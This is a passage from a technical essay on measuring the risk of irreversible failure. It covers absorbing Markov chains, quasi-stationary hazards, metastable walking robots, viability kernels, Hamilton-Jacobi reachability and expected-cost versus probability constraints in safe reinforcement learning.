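These two means differ by only 10 percent, but the chances of an early loss are very different. The row sums of $Q^{10}$ show that the craft is lost within ten days with probability 0.34 percent if it starts out normal and 6.6 percent if it starts on backup. Over 1,000 days the probabilities are much closer, at 60 and 63 percent.

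The same matrix handles a system that can also reach permanent safety. Suppose that a craft running normally has a 0.001 chance each day of settling into a stable orbit, where nothing can go wrong, and that its chance of staying in the normal state falls to 0.989. The fundamental matrix becomes

$$(I-Q)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 500 & 50 \\ 450 & 55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probability that the craft is ever lost is the expected number of days it spends on backup times 0.01, the chance of loss on each of those days. It is 50 percent if the craft starts out normal and 55 percent if it starts on backup.

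### Equal downtime, unequal chances of failure

For repairable systems, occupancy and the frequency of failure are connected by a simple formula. If a system has occupancy $L$ and each visit to the unsafe set lasts $d$ steps on average, then a long run of $N$ steps contains about $LN$ unsafe steps, which make up about $LN/d$ separate visits. The entry rate, the number of failures per step, is therefore

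$$\text{entry rate} = \frac{L}{d}$$

An operator who reports only $L$ leaves out the length of stay, and without it nobody can work out how often the system fails. Take two of Gershwin's unreliable machines:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing per step, $p$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Chance of repair per step, $r$ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average length of an outage | 1 step | 100 steps |
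| Occupancy, $p/(p+r)$ | 1/10,001 | 1/10,001 |
| Failures per million steps | about 100 | about 1 |
| Mean time to first failure | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps | 63% | 1.0% |

With one-minute steps, machine A is down for one minute about once a week, and machine B is down for an hour and forty minutes about once every two years, so their total downtime is about the same over the long run. But if the machines are valves in a chemical plant, and any failure releases a gas that kills people nearby, machine A is more than 60 times as likely as machine B to kill someone in the next 10,000 minutes.

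Dividing the time spent in unsafe states by the length of a stay gives the average number of failures, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. The average can be much larger than the probability when failures come in bursts. If a system averages one failure per 10,000 steps but always fails in quick bursts of ten, it averages 0.1 bursts per 10,000 steps. If the bursts occur independently, its chance of at least one failure in that time is only about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent for machine A.

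### Hazards that fall towards zero

Many real hazards change over time, and a falling hazard does not always leave a chance of surviving forever. Number the steps from $t = 1$ and let the hazard be $1/(t+1)$, so that it runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of getting through step $t$ is $t/(t+1)$, and in the product each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

$$S_N = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdots\frac{N}{N+1} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

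This tends to zero, so failure is certain even though the hazard becomes as small as anyone likes.

The hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which leave an even chance of never failing, are given by $1/(t+1)^2$. To derive that chance, factor each term of the product:

$$1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+2}{t+1}$$

The first factors multiply to $1/(N+1)$, as before. The second factors are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, which multiply to $(N+2)/2$. Together,

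$$S_N = \frac{N+2}{2(N+1)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{2}$$

The general condition is that, for hazards below 1, a system has some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of its hazards is finite. One half of the proof uses the inequality $1-h \le e^{-h}$, which gives

$$S_N \le e^{-(h_0 + h_1 + \cdots + h_{N-1})}$$

so an infinite sum forces survival to zero. For the other half, suppose that the sum is finite. After some step, all the remaining hazards together add up to less than 1/2. The probability of failing after that step is at most their sum, so a system that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing. It does have some chance of getting that far, because each of the earlier hazards is below 1.

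In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply this condition to the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They work in continuous time, so the hazard $\delta_t$ is a rate, the cumulative risk is $X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt$, and the probability of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which rises without limit. Passing through every level twice as fast then halves $X$. If $X$ were 2, halving it would raise the chance of survival from 14 to 37 percent. If technology stopped advancing at any level with a positive hazard, $X$ would be infinite and catastrophe would be certain.

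That conclusion relies on everything speeding up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. The hazard is technology, which grows as $(1+t)^k$, multiplied by a safety factor of $(1+t)^{-2}$ that does not depend on $k$. With $k = 0.5$, $X$ is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. Faster growth, with $k = 1.5$, makes the hazard $(1+t)^{-0.5}$, which still falls to zero but has an infinite sum over time, so the chance of survival is zero.

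I'm not sure how much weight anyone should put on surviving forever, though. A civilisation with a constant hazard of 0.01 percent a year is certain to end eventually, but it has a 99 percent chance of lasting another century. Like long-run occupancy, the probability of ever failing is the same for every constant hazard above zero, so a failure probability usually needs a stated time horizon to be useful.

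### Why hazards often settle down

The hazard of a finite chain with fixed probabilities often approaches a positive constant, unlike the hazards in those examples. For instance, if the spacecraft that can only end up lost starts out normal, its hazard is zero on the first day, because it must switch to backup before it can be lost. If it starts on backup, its first-day hazard is 0.01. After about 60 days, both hazards are within roughly 1 percent of 0.00092.

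The reason is that the craft still working settle into a mixture of 90.8 percent running normally and 9.2 percent on backup, and these proportions stay the same as craft are lost. Such a mixture is called a quasi-stationary distribution. Each day 1 percent of those on backup are lost, so the daily hazard for the whole group is $0.092 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00092$.

Méléard and Villemonais (2011) survey the theory in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*. Biologists use it for populations that are bound to die out but may last a long time first. If the working states of a finite chain can all reach one another and have no fixed cycle, the chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and the distribution of the surviving systems approaches it from any starting state. Méléard and Villemonais credit this result to Darroch and Seneta.

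A system that starts in the quasi-stationary distribution has a constant hazard. If it survives $s$ steps, its state still has that distribution, so its chance of surviving another $t$ steps is the same as at the start. Hence $S_{s+t} = S_s S_t$, which for whole steps means that $S_n = \lambda^n$ for some number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) shows that the distribution is a left eigenvector of $Q$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, so one step of the chain multiplies the whole distribution by $\lambda$, and the rest of the probability goes to failure. For the spacecraft, $\lambda \approx 0.99908$.

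The constant hazard is informative only if systems survive long enough to reach it. Méléard and Villemonais illustrate this with a population whose size changes at random until a catastrophe wipes it out. When catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time, the distribution of population size has nearly settled while about 97 percent of populations are still alive. At a rate of 0.5, it has settled to the same degree only when fewer than one in a million are left. The hazard in their example is the same at every population size, but if a system failed this quickly and its hazard depended on its state, almost every failure would come before the hazard levelled off.

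### Walking machines that are certain to fall

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, observe that a robot walking on rough ground will eventually fall with probability one under many models of the terrain, including any in which the slope varies according to a bell curve. The robot is therefore not stable, but calling it unstable would be unhelpful if it can walk for days. They use the physics term "metastable" for a system that behaves well for a long time but is certain to stop doing so eventually.

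Byl and Tedrake began with the rimless wheel, a set of spokes around a central mass that rolls downhill by tipping from one spoke to the next. Their wheel had eight spokes. On an even slope of 8 degrees, it settles to a fixed speed and rolls forever. They made the ground uneven by drawing a new slope at random for each step, with a mean of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. Falling was the absorbing state, and it included every case in which the wheel was too slow to complete its next step.

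To turn this into a finite chain, they divided the wheel's possible speeds into 250 values and added the fallen state. For each speed they calculated the next speed under 601 different slopes, and these results, weighted by the probability of each slope, gave the transition matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the fallen state, where all the probability ends up. The two after it describe what happens before the fall:

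- $\lambda_2 = 0.999998446$ is the probability of completing another step once the wheel has settled into its quasi-stationary distribution. The hazard is $1-\lambda_2$, or about 1.6 in a million, and the mean time to a fall is $1/(1-\lambda_2)$, about 643,600 steps.
- $\lambda_3 \approx 0.50009$ describes how quickly the wheel forgets its starting speed. The slowest-fading effect of that speed is halved at every step.

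A single number is adequate here because of the gap between these two eigenvalues. The effect of the wheel's starting state fades within a few steps, and the hazard then stays almost constant for hundreds of thousands more. Byl and Tedrake found that the wheel's mean time to a fall was nearly the same for almost every starting speed.

Most of the wheel's falls begin with a sudden transition out of its usual speeds, and few follow a period of dangerously slow rolling. Time spent at low speed would therefore be a poor warning sign for this machine, even though low speed defines a fall.

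Byl and Tedrake's second model was the compass-gait walker, which has two stiff legs joined at the hip and no motor. They compared two versions with different mass distributions on a 4-degree downhill slope. Both can walk forever if the slope is even and they start well. With terrain noise of 0.5 degrees, one lasts about 180,000 steps on average and the other about 20. Once the chance of falling at each step has become constant for each walker, the first has a 99.9 percent chance of completing another 100 steps and the second about 0.6 percent. Yet the long-run share of time spent fallen is 100 percent for both.

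These figures, including the wheel's 643,600 steps, come from a model rather than from counting falls, so the means are only as accurate as the equations of motion and the assumed terrain. Dividing the speeds into a grid also adds a little noise. The method stops working for very even ground, because a computer cannot distinguish an eigenvalue of $1 - 10^{-14}$ from 1.

Byl and Tedrake then used the mean time to a fall as a design goal. They gave a compass-gait walker a motor at the hip and a push from the toe, and searched for the control policy that would keep it walking longest. On ground whose height varied by about 1 centimetre per step, the walker lasted about 76 steps with a policy that used only the statistics of the terrain, and about 12,000 steps with one that also used the height of the next step.

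The search used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 to make the calculation converge, so it did not strictly maximise the mean. By the random-deadline identity for $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]$, it minimised the chance of a fall before a deadline only nine steps away on average. This probably did little harm for a walker that quickly forgets its past, because a policy that makes the next few steps safe will tend to keep the robot walking for a long time. Byl reports in *Metastable legged-robot locomotion* (2008) that her walking models largely forgot their starting conditions within one to three steps, but she warns that some problems need longer planning to avoid a dead end or a cliff.

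Testing on repeating terrain can also hide the hazard. When the terrain repeated every seven metres, the controlled walker often settled into a repeating pattern of about twenty footholds that it could follow forever, so Byl and Tedrake could no longer tell good policies apart. They add that many laboratory robots walk in circles over the same floor.

Researchers have since applied the method to robots that learn their behaviour through machine learning. Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, trained a simulated two-legged robot by reinforcement learning and then pushed it at random. The robot lasted about 32 steps on average when pushed in 60 percent of gait cycles, and about 117 when pushed in 20 percent. It therefore lasted 3.7 times as long with a third as many pushes per cycle, perhaps because it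 had more time to recover between them.

### Where the mean time to failure misleads

A wheel that takes a mean of 643,600 steps to fall may fall much sooner. With a constant hazard, 63 percent of systems fail before the mean, and the single most likely moment of failure is the first step. One wheel in ten falls within about 68,000 steps and one in a hundred within 6,500. Saglam and Byl calculate the spread for their coin game, where the standard deviation is 10,098.5 tosses, almost equal to the mean of about 10,099.

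Mattos, Mejía-Monasterio and colleagues (2012), in *First passages in bounded domains*, devised a test of whether a mean is representative. They released two simulated particles from the same point and let them drift at random until each hit an absorbing edge, at times $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. They calculated the ratio $\tau_1/(\tau_1+\tau_2)$ for many such pairs. If the ratio is usually near 1/2, the two particles tend to last about equally long and the mean is a fair guide to either. But from some starting points the ratio was usually near 0 or 1, so one particle typically lasted many times as long as the other. Mattos and Mejía-Monasterio (2013), in *Trajectory-to-trajectory fluctuations in first-passage phenomena in bounded domains*, conclude that the mean is generally meaningful only for particles that start far enough from the absorbing edge.

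A constant hazard is exactly the boundary case between these two patterns, because it makes every value of the ratio equally likely. So even in the well-behaved case of the rimless wheel, the mean is a poor forecast of when any one machine will fail. The mean is a better forecast for parts that wear out at a predictable age, such as light bulbs that nearly all fail at around 1,000 hours.

Two designs with the same mean time to failure can also have different early risks. If half the units of a design fail at the first step and the other half last exactly 20,000, the mean is about 10,000 steps, the same as for machine A. But the chance of failing within 100 steps is 50 percent, compared with 1 percent for machine A. When failure is irreversible, a buyer should ask for the probability of failure over the period of use and treat the mean as a supplement.

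The starting state can matter even more than it did for the spacecraft. Byl and Tedrake's compass-gait walkers fall within one to four steps on an even slope if they start with positions and speeds from which they can't settle into a regular walk. Talele and Byl mapped states in which their robot was still upright but had a more than 99 percent chance of failing at the next step. A mean time to failure calculated for a robot that has settled into its usual gait doesn't apply to a robot in one of these states.

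The mean time to failure is sometimes infinite, and then it does not measure the danger. If the hazards at successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, half of all systems fail at the first step and every system fails eventually. But the mean is the sum of the survival probabilities, $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \cdots$, which grows without limit because a few systems last extremely long. The mean time to loss is also infinite for any spacecraft with a chance of reaching a permanently safe orbit, whether its chance of being lost first is 1 percent or 99 percent.

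Some dangers have no steady rate. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing state risk, the risk of remaining in a state, from step risk, the risk of moving to a new one. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is a state risk, since it grows with each year of waiting. A step risk arises only once the transition begins, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

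A rocket launch with a 5 percent chance of disaster during its ten-minute ascent is a simpler case. Dividing the 5 percent by ten gives a hazard per minute, but that number would be useless for predicting the risk in the second hour in orbit. Postponing the launch by ten years would delay the average date of a loss by ten years without making the launch any safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model of technology, in which each dangerous experiment carries its own chance of catastrophe regardless of when it takes place. For risks of this kind, it makes more sense to count experiments than years. Doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only skipping some of them lowers it. Ten experiments with a 1 percent risk each have a 9.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whether they take a year or a century.

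## Reachability: the states from which failure can still be avoided

A failure probability describes a system under one policy, so a high probability may only mean that the policy is bad. Control theorists therefore look for the states from which at least one policy would keep the system out of the unsafe set forever. They call the set of these states the viability kernel. In a state outside both the unsafe set and the kernel, the system hasn't failed yet, but no policy can stop it from failing.

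### A car that can no longer stop

Suppose that a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a wall, on a road too narrow for it to swerve, and that its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². To stop from speed $v$ with braking $a$, it needs a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \cdot 6} = 75 \text{ metres}$$

If the wall is 60 metres away, the car can no longer avoid hitting it. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the wall 2.8 seconds later at about 13 m/s. Until the impact, its count of unsafe states is zero, the same as for a car 80 metres from the wall, which can still stop with 5 metres to spare.

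The viability kernel consists of all combinations of distance $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/12$. At 60 metres, the car can still stop from any speed up to 26.8 m/s. A driver who approaches at a constant 30 m/s leaves the kernel 75 metres from the wall, 2.5 seconds before reaching it. The crash becomes unavoidable at that point, so anyone who logs only crashes will date the irreversible step 2.5 seconds too late.

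Engineers usually find the viability kernel by working backwards from failure. The backward reachable set for a horizon of $t$ seconds contains every state from which the system enters the unsafe set within $t$ seconds, whatever the controller does. (Some authors call this a "tube" and reserve "set" for arrival after exactly $t$ seconds.) A car that brakes from 30 m/s covers 48 metres in two seconds, so at that speed the two-second set contains every state in which an obstacle is less than 48 metres ahead. For five seconds the limit is 75 metres, and longer horizons add nothing because the car has stopped by then. The viability kernel contains the states that are outside the backward reachable set however long the horizon.

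When the number of states is finite, the same calculation works by elimination. It starts with all the states outside the unsafe set, deletes any state in which every available action could lead out of the remaining set, and repeats until a round deletes nothing. The states left over form the kernel.

Using the kernel, a supervisor can let a driver, or a program that is still learning, do anything until the car is about to leave the kernel, and brake only then. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* recommends this kind of supervision for learned policies, which it treats as untrusted. However, the supervision depends on an accurate model of the car. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, and a supervisor that assumes 6 m/s² will brake too late.

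*A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, addresses this problem by starting with a conservative safe set and updating it as the robot gathers data about its own dynamics. On a dry road, that would mean braking at 112.5 metres until the supervisor had learned that 75 were enough. When a crash is irreversible, avoiding it is usually worth the lost time. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) describes a supervisor that also steps in when new observations reduce confidence in the model. In the experiments, a quadrotor drone learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

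### Judging a run by its worst moment

The kernel gives a yes-or-no answer, but it is useful to know how close the answer was. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when state $s$ is unsafe. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function, named after the type of differential equation that it satisfies in continuous time, is the best achievable worst margin along a path:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t)$$

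Here $\pi$ is the policy and $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ on the path that starts from $s$. For the car, $h$ is the distance to the wall, which is negative beyond the wall, as if the car could drive through it. For a car moving towards the wall, $V = d - v^2/12$. At 30 m/s, $V$ is 5 metres for the car 80 metres away and −15 metres for the car 60 metres away. The kernel is the set of states where $V$ is zero or more.

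*CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety supervision for different kinds of robots, gives the step-by-step version. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to the state $f(s,a)$, then

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}$$

The worst margin of a run is either the current margin or the worst future margin, and the controller can improve only the future one.

High safety margins can offset a low one in a sum, but not in a minimum. Suppose one run has margins of 9, 9, −1 and 9, while another has a margin of 2 at each of its four steps. The first run has the larger total, 26 against 8, but its minimum is −1 and the other's is 2. If the first run continues for a million more steps with a margin of 9 at each, its total and average keep rising, but its minimum stays at −1, because a further step can lower a minimum but never raise it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi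 safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, accordingly call additive payoffs "unsuitable for reasoning about safety".

That verdict needs a qualification, since later good behaviour can't reduce a running count of unsafe steps either. It can only lower the average, or offset the unsafe steps if the designer adds rewards and penalties together. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected total of non-negative safety costs is zero exactly when the policy never violates the safety condition. The problem arises when the designer allows a total above zero.

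The minimum also reflects only the worst violation in a run. Ganai and colleagues point out that a learning program therefore gets no credit for improving elsewhere in the run. It might also commit any number of lesser violations after a large one. This hardly matters when failure can happen only once, but it does matter when a car scrapes a series of parked vehicles.

### How discounting moves the boundary

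Solving for $V$ on a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables, distance and speed, give 10,000 grid points, while a system with 18 variables has $10^{36}$. Reinforcement learning can approximate the value from samples, but the recursion for $V$ is poorly suited to learning.

To see why, consider a car parked 10 metres from the wall, and suppose that a program begins with an estimate of −50 for every state. The recursion gives $\min\{10, -50\} = -50$ for the parked car, so the wrong estimate confirms itself and never changes. Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version that avoids this:

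$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\Big\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first update raises the parked car's estimate from −50 to −49.4, and each later update removes 1 percent of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches 10. In general, every update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. This property, called contraction, ensures that the learning process has only one possible end point. Fisac and colleagues used the method to learn safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 variables.

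Discounting shifts the boundary between safe and doomed states, so it classifies some doomed states as safe. This happens because every step gives the present margin a weight of $1-\gamma$, and the present margin of a doomed car is still positive. For the car at 30 m/s, with ten steps a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value is positive at any distance above 63.5 metres, although the car is doomed between 63.5 and 75 metres. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the boundary is at 73.7 metres. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

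The error always overstates safety, because the present margin is never smaller than the minimum over the whole run. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that such formulations achieve contraction by changing what the reachable set means. It instead proposes a recursion based on an accumulated cost, and in its numerical experiments the resulting boundary agrees with the exact method's.

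Permanent failure also makes it harder to learn from samples. According to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, methods that learn this way need many samples for a good estimate, which makes safety hard to guarantee when the system has a limited number of attempts.

### When noise leaves no safe state

Real systems face disturbances that the controller doesn't choose, such as wind, bumps and faults. The traditional approach treats these as an opponent's moves and identifies the states that are safe in the worst case. In the version in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the opponent may react to the controller's actions but can't foresee them.

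Suppose a drone must stay within a strip extending 1 metre either side of a line. Each second it can move 0.3 metres, and the wind can push it by up to 0.3 metres. The drone can always cancel the worst gust, so every position in the strip is safe. If the wind can push it by up to 0.4 metres, the worst-case wind moves it a net 0.1 metres outward every second and eventually forces it out from any starting position. The worst-case kernel therefore shrinks from the whole strip to nothing as soon as the wind becomes stronger than the motors. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives similar conditions for a broader class of systems and gives a disturbance size beyond which no policy can guarantee safety.

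However, a drone in the stronger wind may still avoid failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes states in the worst-case backward reachable set as "guaranteed to violate the safety constraints", but this holds only if the disturbance takes its worst course, and an ordinary wind doesn't always blow toward the edge of the strip.

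With unbounded noise, the worst-case kernel is empty even when failure is very unlikely. If gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of any size is possible, so no position is certain to be safe. Suppose the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the drone now has motors strong enough to bring it back to the line before each gust. Only a gust of at least ten standard deviations would push it out of the strip. The probability of such a gust is about $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$ per second, so the drone would last about $2 \times 10^{15}$ years on average.

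The probability of staying safe for ever isn't helpful here. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a system with unbounded disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability one over an infinite horizon.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) states that if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves, the probability of permanent safety is the chance of reaching that region before failure, and that otherwise the probability is zero. The spacecraft that may settle into a stable orbit is an example of the first case. This division is right for bounded safe sets but too strict for unbounded ones. Suppose a probe starts 10 metres from a hazard and moves away by 1 metre per step on average, with normally distributed noise of 1 metre. There is no region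 that it is certain never to leave, but its risk of failure at each step falls so fast that the sum over all steps is finite, and its chance of ever drifting back to the hazard is at most about two in a billion.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) relies on a region that the system never leaves once it enters. The method bounds the probability of safely reaching such a region within a finite number of steps, after which the system remains safe. Without such a region, engineers can generally guarantee safety only over a finite horizon.

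### The probability of staying safe over a horizon

Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, showed how to find the policy with the best chance of staying safe for $N$ steps. Let $A$ be the set of safe states, and let $\mathbf{1}_A(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is safe and 0 otherwise. The product

$$\mathbf{1}_A(s_0)\cdot\mathbf{1}_A(s_1)\cdots\mathbf{1}_A(s_N)$$

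is 1 if every state in the run is safe and 0 if even one is not. A product of zeros and ones equals their minimum, so this is again a measure that later good behaviour can't repair. Its average over runs is the probability of staying safe.

Abate and colleagues compute the best achievable probability backwards from the end. With no steps left, $V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_A(s)$. For earlier steps, in a process with finitely many states,

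$$V_k(s) = \mathbf{1}_A(s)\,\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k+1}(s')$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. An unsafe state gets a value of zero whatever could follow it. A safe state gets the average value of the states that may come next, under the best action.

Suppose that a spacecraft on its backup systems has a choice each day. If it waits, it is lost with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays on backup. If it restarts its main systems, it is lost with probability 0.03 and otherwise runs normally. A craft that runs normally switches to backup with probability 0.01 a day. The recursion gives these survival probabilities:

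| Days left | Running normally | On backup | Best action on backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none needed |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9900 | wait |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.9801 | wait |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.9703 | wait |
| 4 | 0.9994 | 0.9697 | restart |

The restart is worth its risk only if at least four days remain. With fewer, the mission ends before the benefit of restarting can outweigh the risk, so waiting is safer. The safest policy depends on the horizon, which an engineer has to choose to match the real mission. An artificially short horizon would favour policies that leave the craft in a bad state on the last day.

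In their own example, Abate and colleagues tried to keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours, in 60 steps of ten minutes, when it was 6 °C outside. Only one room could be heated at a time, the temperatures had normally distributed noise, and one in five commands to switch the heating went wrong or came late. From starting temperatures near the middle of the range, the best policy kept both rooms within limits with a probability of at least 0.97. Near the edges the probability was much lower, with plotted contours as low as 0.5. The best action in each state hardly changed until the last few steps.

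For larger systems, engineers often compute only a bound on the probability of failure. One common method uses a barrier function, which is never negative and is at least 1 on every unsafe state. If it starts no higher than $\eta$ and rises by at most $\beta$ per step on average, the chance of failure within $H$ steps is at most $\eta + \beta H$. This bound is valid but can be much higher than the true probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian consider a point that drifts at random between −1 and 1, in steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, and starts within 0.25 of the centre. A carefully chosen barrier function guarantees a probability of at least 0.83 that the point stays safe for ten steps, while the true probability is about 0.99. A crude one gives no guarantee, because $\beta$ has to hold for the worst state, and half of all steps from the edge lead out. Laurenti and Lahijanian also show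 that dividing the states into ever finer cells converges to the true probability but takes more computation.

### Learning the probability from experience

Ganai and colleagues developed RESPO, which extends an earlier reachability-based learning method from noise-free to noisy systems. They argue that a yes-or-no safe set is too conservative for noisy systems, because even the best policy has some chance of failing from many states. RESPO trains a neural network to estimate that chance. The training target is 1 in an unsafe state, and otherwise $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next state. By the random-deadline identity, the exact solution is the probability of failing before a random deadline, so it understates the risk of distant failures.

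The program uses this estimate to balance two aims. Where failure is unlikely, it mainly pursues its task while trying to keep violations at zero, and where failure is likely, it mainly tries to minimise the discounted total of violations and return to safety. Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated robots and drones with up to 76 observed variables. In a running task, it achieved the highest reward among the safety methods, with no violations. In a task of pressing buttons among moving obstacles, a rival method that scored runs by their worst violation achieved slightly more reward but committed over three times as many violations. A conventional method with a violation budget of zero was safe but achieved almost nothing.

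These results measure accumulated violations in tasks where a robot can continue after a violation. For irreversible failure, the relevant figure would be the share of runs with at least one violation. Ganai and colleagues leave safety within a single lifetime and during training to future work.

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly constrain the probability that a program reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The program must keep this probability at or above a chosen minimum while using as little energy or effort as possible. It learns a discounted value that is provably no higher than the true probability of success, but this lower bound becomes too low to be useful over long runs. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that is certain to arrive safely after 200 steps gets a bound of only 0.13,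 so it would fail a requirement of 0.5.

Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the value by an estimate of the average discount on successful runs. The program then learns much better policies, but they acknowledge the corrected figure is "not a certified probability bound". With a required probability of 0.5 and 10 percent noise in the actions, two simulated robots reached their goals in 94 and 80 percent of runs. A simpler recursion with the same correction achieved 32 and 44 percent. Requiring a probability of 0.8 or more raised the costs sharply but increased success only slightly. For a dangerous system, these success rates would need breaking down, because they don't distinguish a disaster from a delay.

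Jiang and colleagues apply reachability to a real car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Five professional drivers made more than 300 test drives, and the team mirrored and shifted the recordings to produce 4.4 million samples. About 35 percent of the resulting trajectories included a collision. If failure could happen only once, such data could be collected only in simulation. The team used the samples to learn a discounted reachability value. As in the braking example, the region from which the car can't avoid the obstacle grows with speed. Between 10 and 15 m/s, it grows mostly along the road in front of the obstacle.

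The next step was to train a steering policy in simulation with this value as a safety cost. The cost is zero in states that the learned value classifies as safe, and rises to at most 1 in dangerous ones. Over ten random seeds, the policy never collided and always returned to its lane and reached the target. A version that used only the present margin also never collided, but it reached the target in only 70 percent of runs. On the real car, the peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner. Looking ahead clearly helped the car recover after the swerve, but ten seeds are too few to show whether the policy avoids rare collisions. If each seed is one run, a policy that crashes one time in ten would still have a 35 percent chance of no crashes in ten runs.

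The training rule also loses the main advantage of reachability. Jiang and colleagues require the *expected* discounted total of the safety cost to be at most 1, which doesn't forbid the car to leave the safe set. Suppose that a crash is unavoidable from the start of a run, and that the car incurs the full safety cost at every step until it crashes after 20 steps. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total is about 18, so the limit permits one such crash in 18 runs if the other runs have no safety cost. If the car crashes after a single step, the total is 1, and the limit permits a crash in every run. The rule therefore allows fast crashes more often than slow ones, whereas a chance constraint on leaving the safe set would treat them alike. The team also penalises collisions in the reward, which gives the policy a separate incentive to avoid them.

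## Limits on expected cost and limits on failure probability in reinforcement learning

Jiang and colleagues capped the expected total of a safety cost for their car. This is the most common safety constraint in reinforcement learning, and it works well for harms that add up step by step. But when a failure can happen only once, the constraint can allow a policy that always fails and rule out one that rarely does.

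### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process assigns each step a reward $r(s,a)$ and a cost $c(s,a)$. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy an expected-cost constraint, meaning that their expected total cost is at most some limit $\xi$. If unsafe steps have cost 1 and all others have cost 0, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. If later steps are also discounted, it is the discounted occupancy without its normalising factor.

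Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attribute the popularity of this constraint to its having the same form as the reward, so that methods built for rewards carry over. To see how, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. These numbers together are called the occupation measure. The designer's problem is then to choose $x$ so as to

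$$\text{maximise } \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) \le \xi$$

The numbers also have to be possible. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, every visit to $s'$ is either a start or a move from somewhere else:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

The objective and constraints are linear in $x$, so for a finite process a standard linear programming solver can find the solution. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{b} x(s,b)$.

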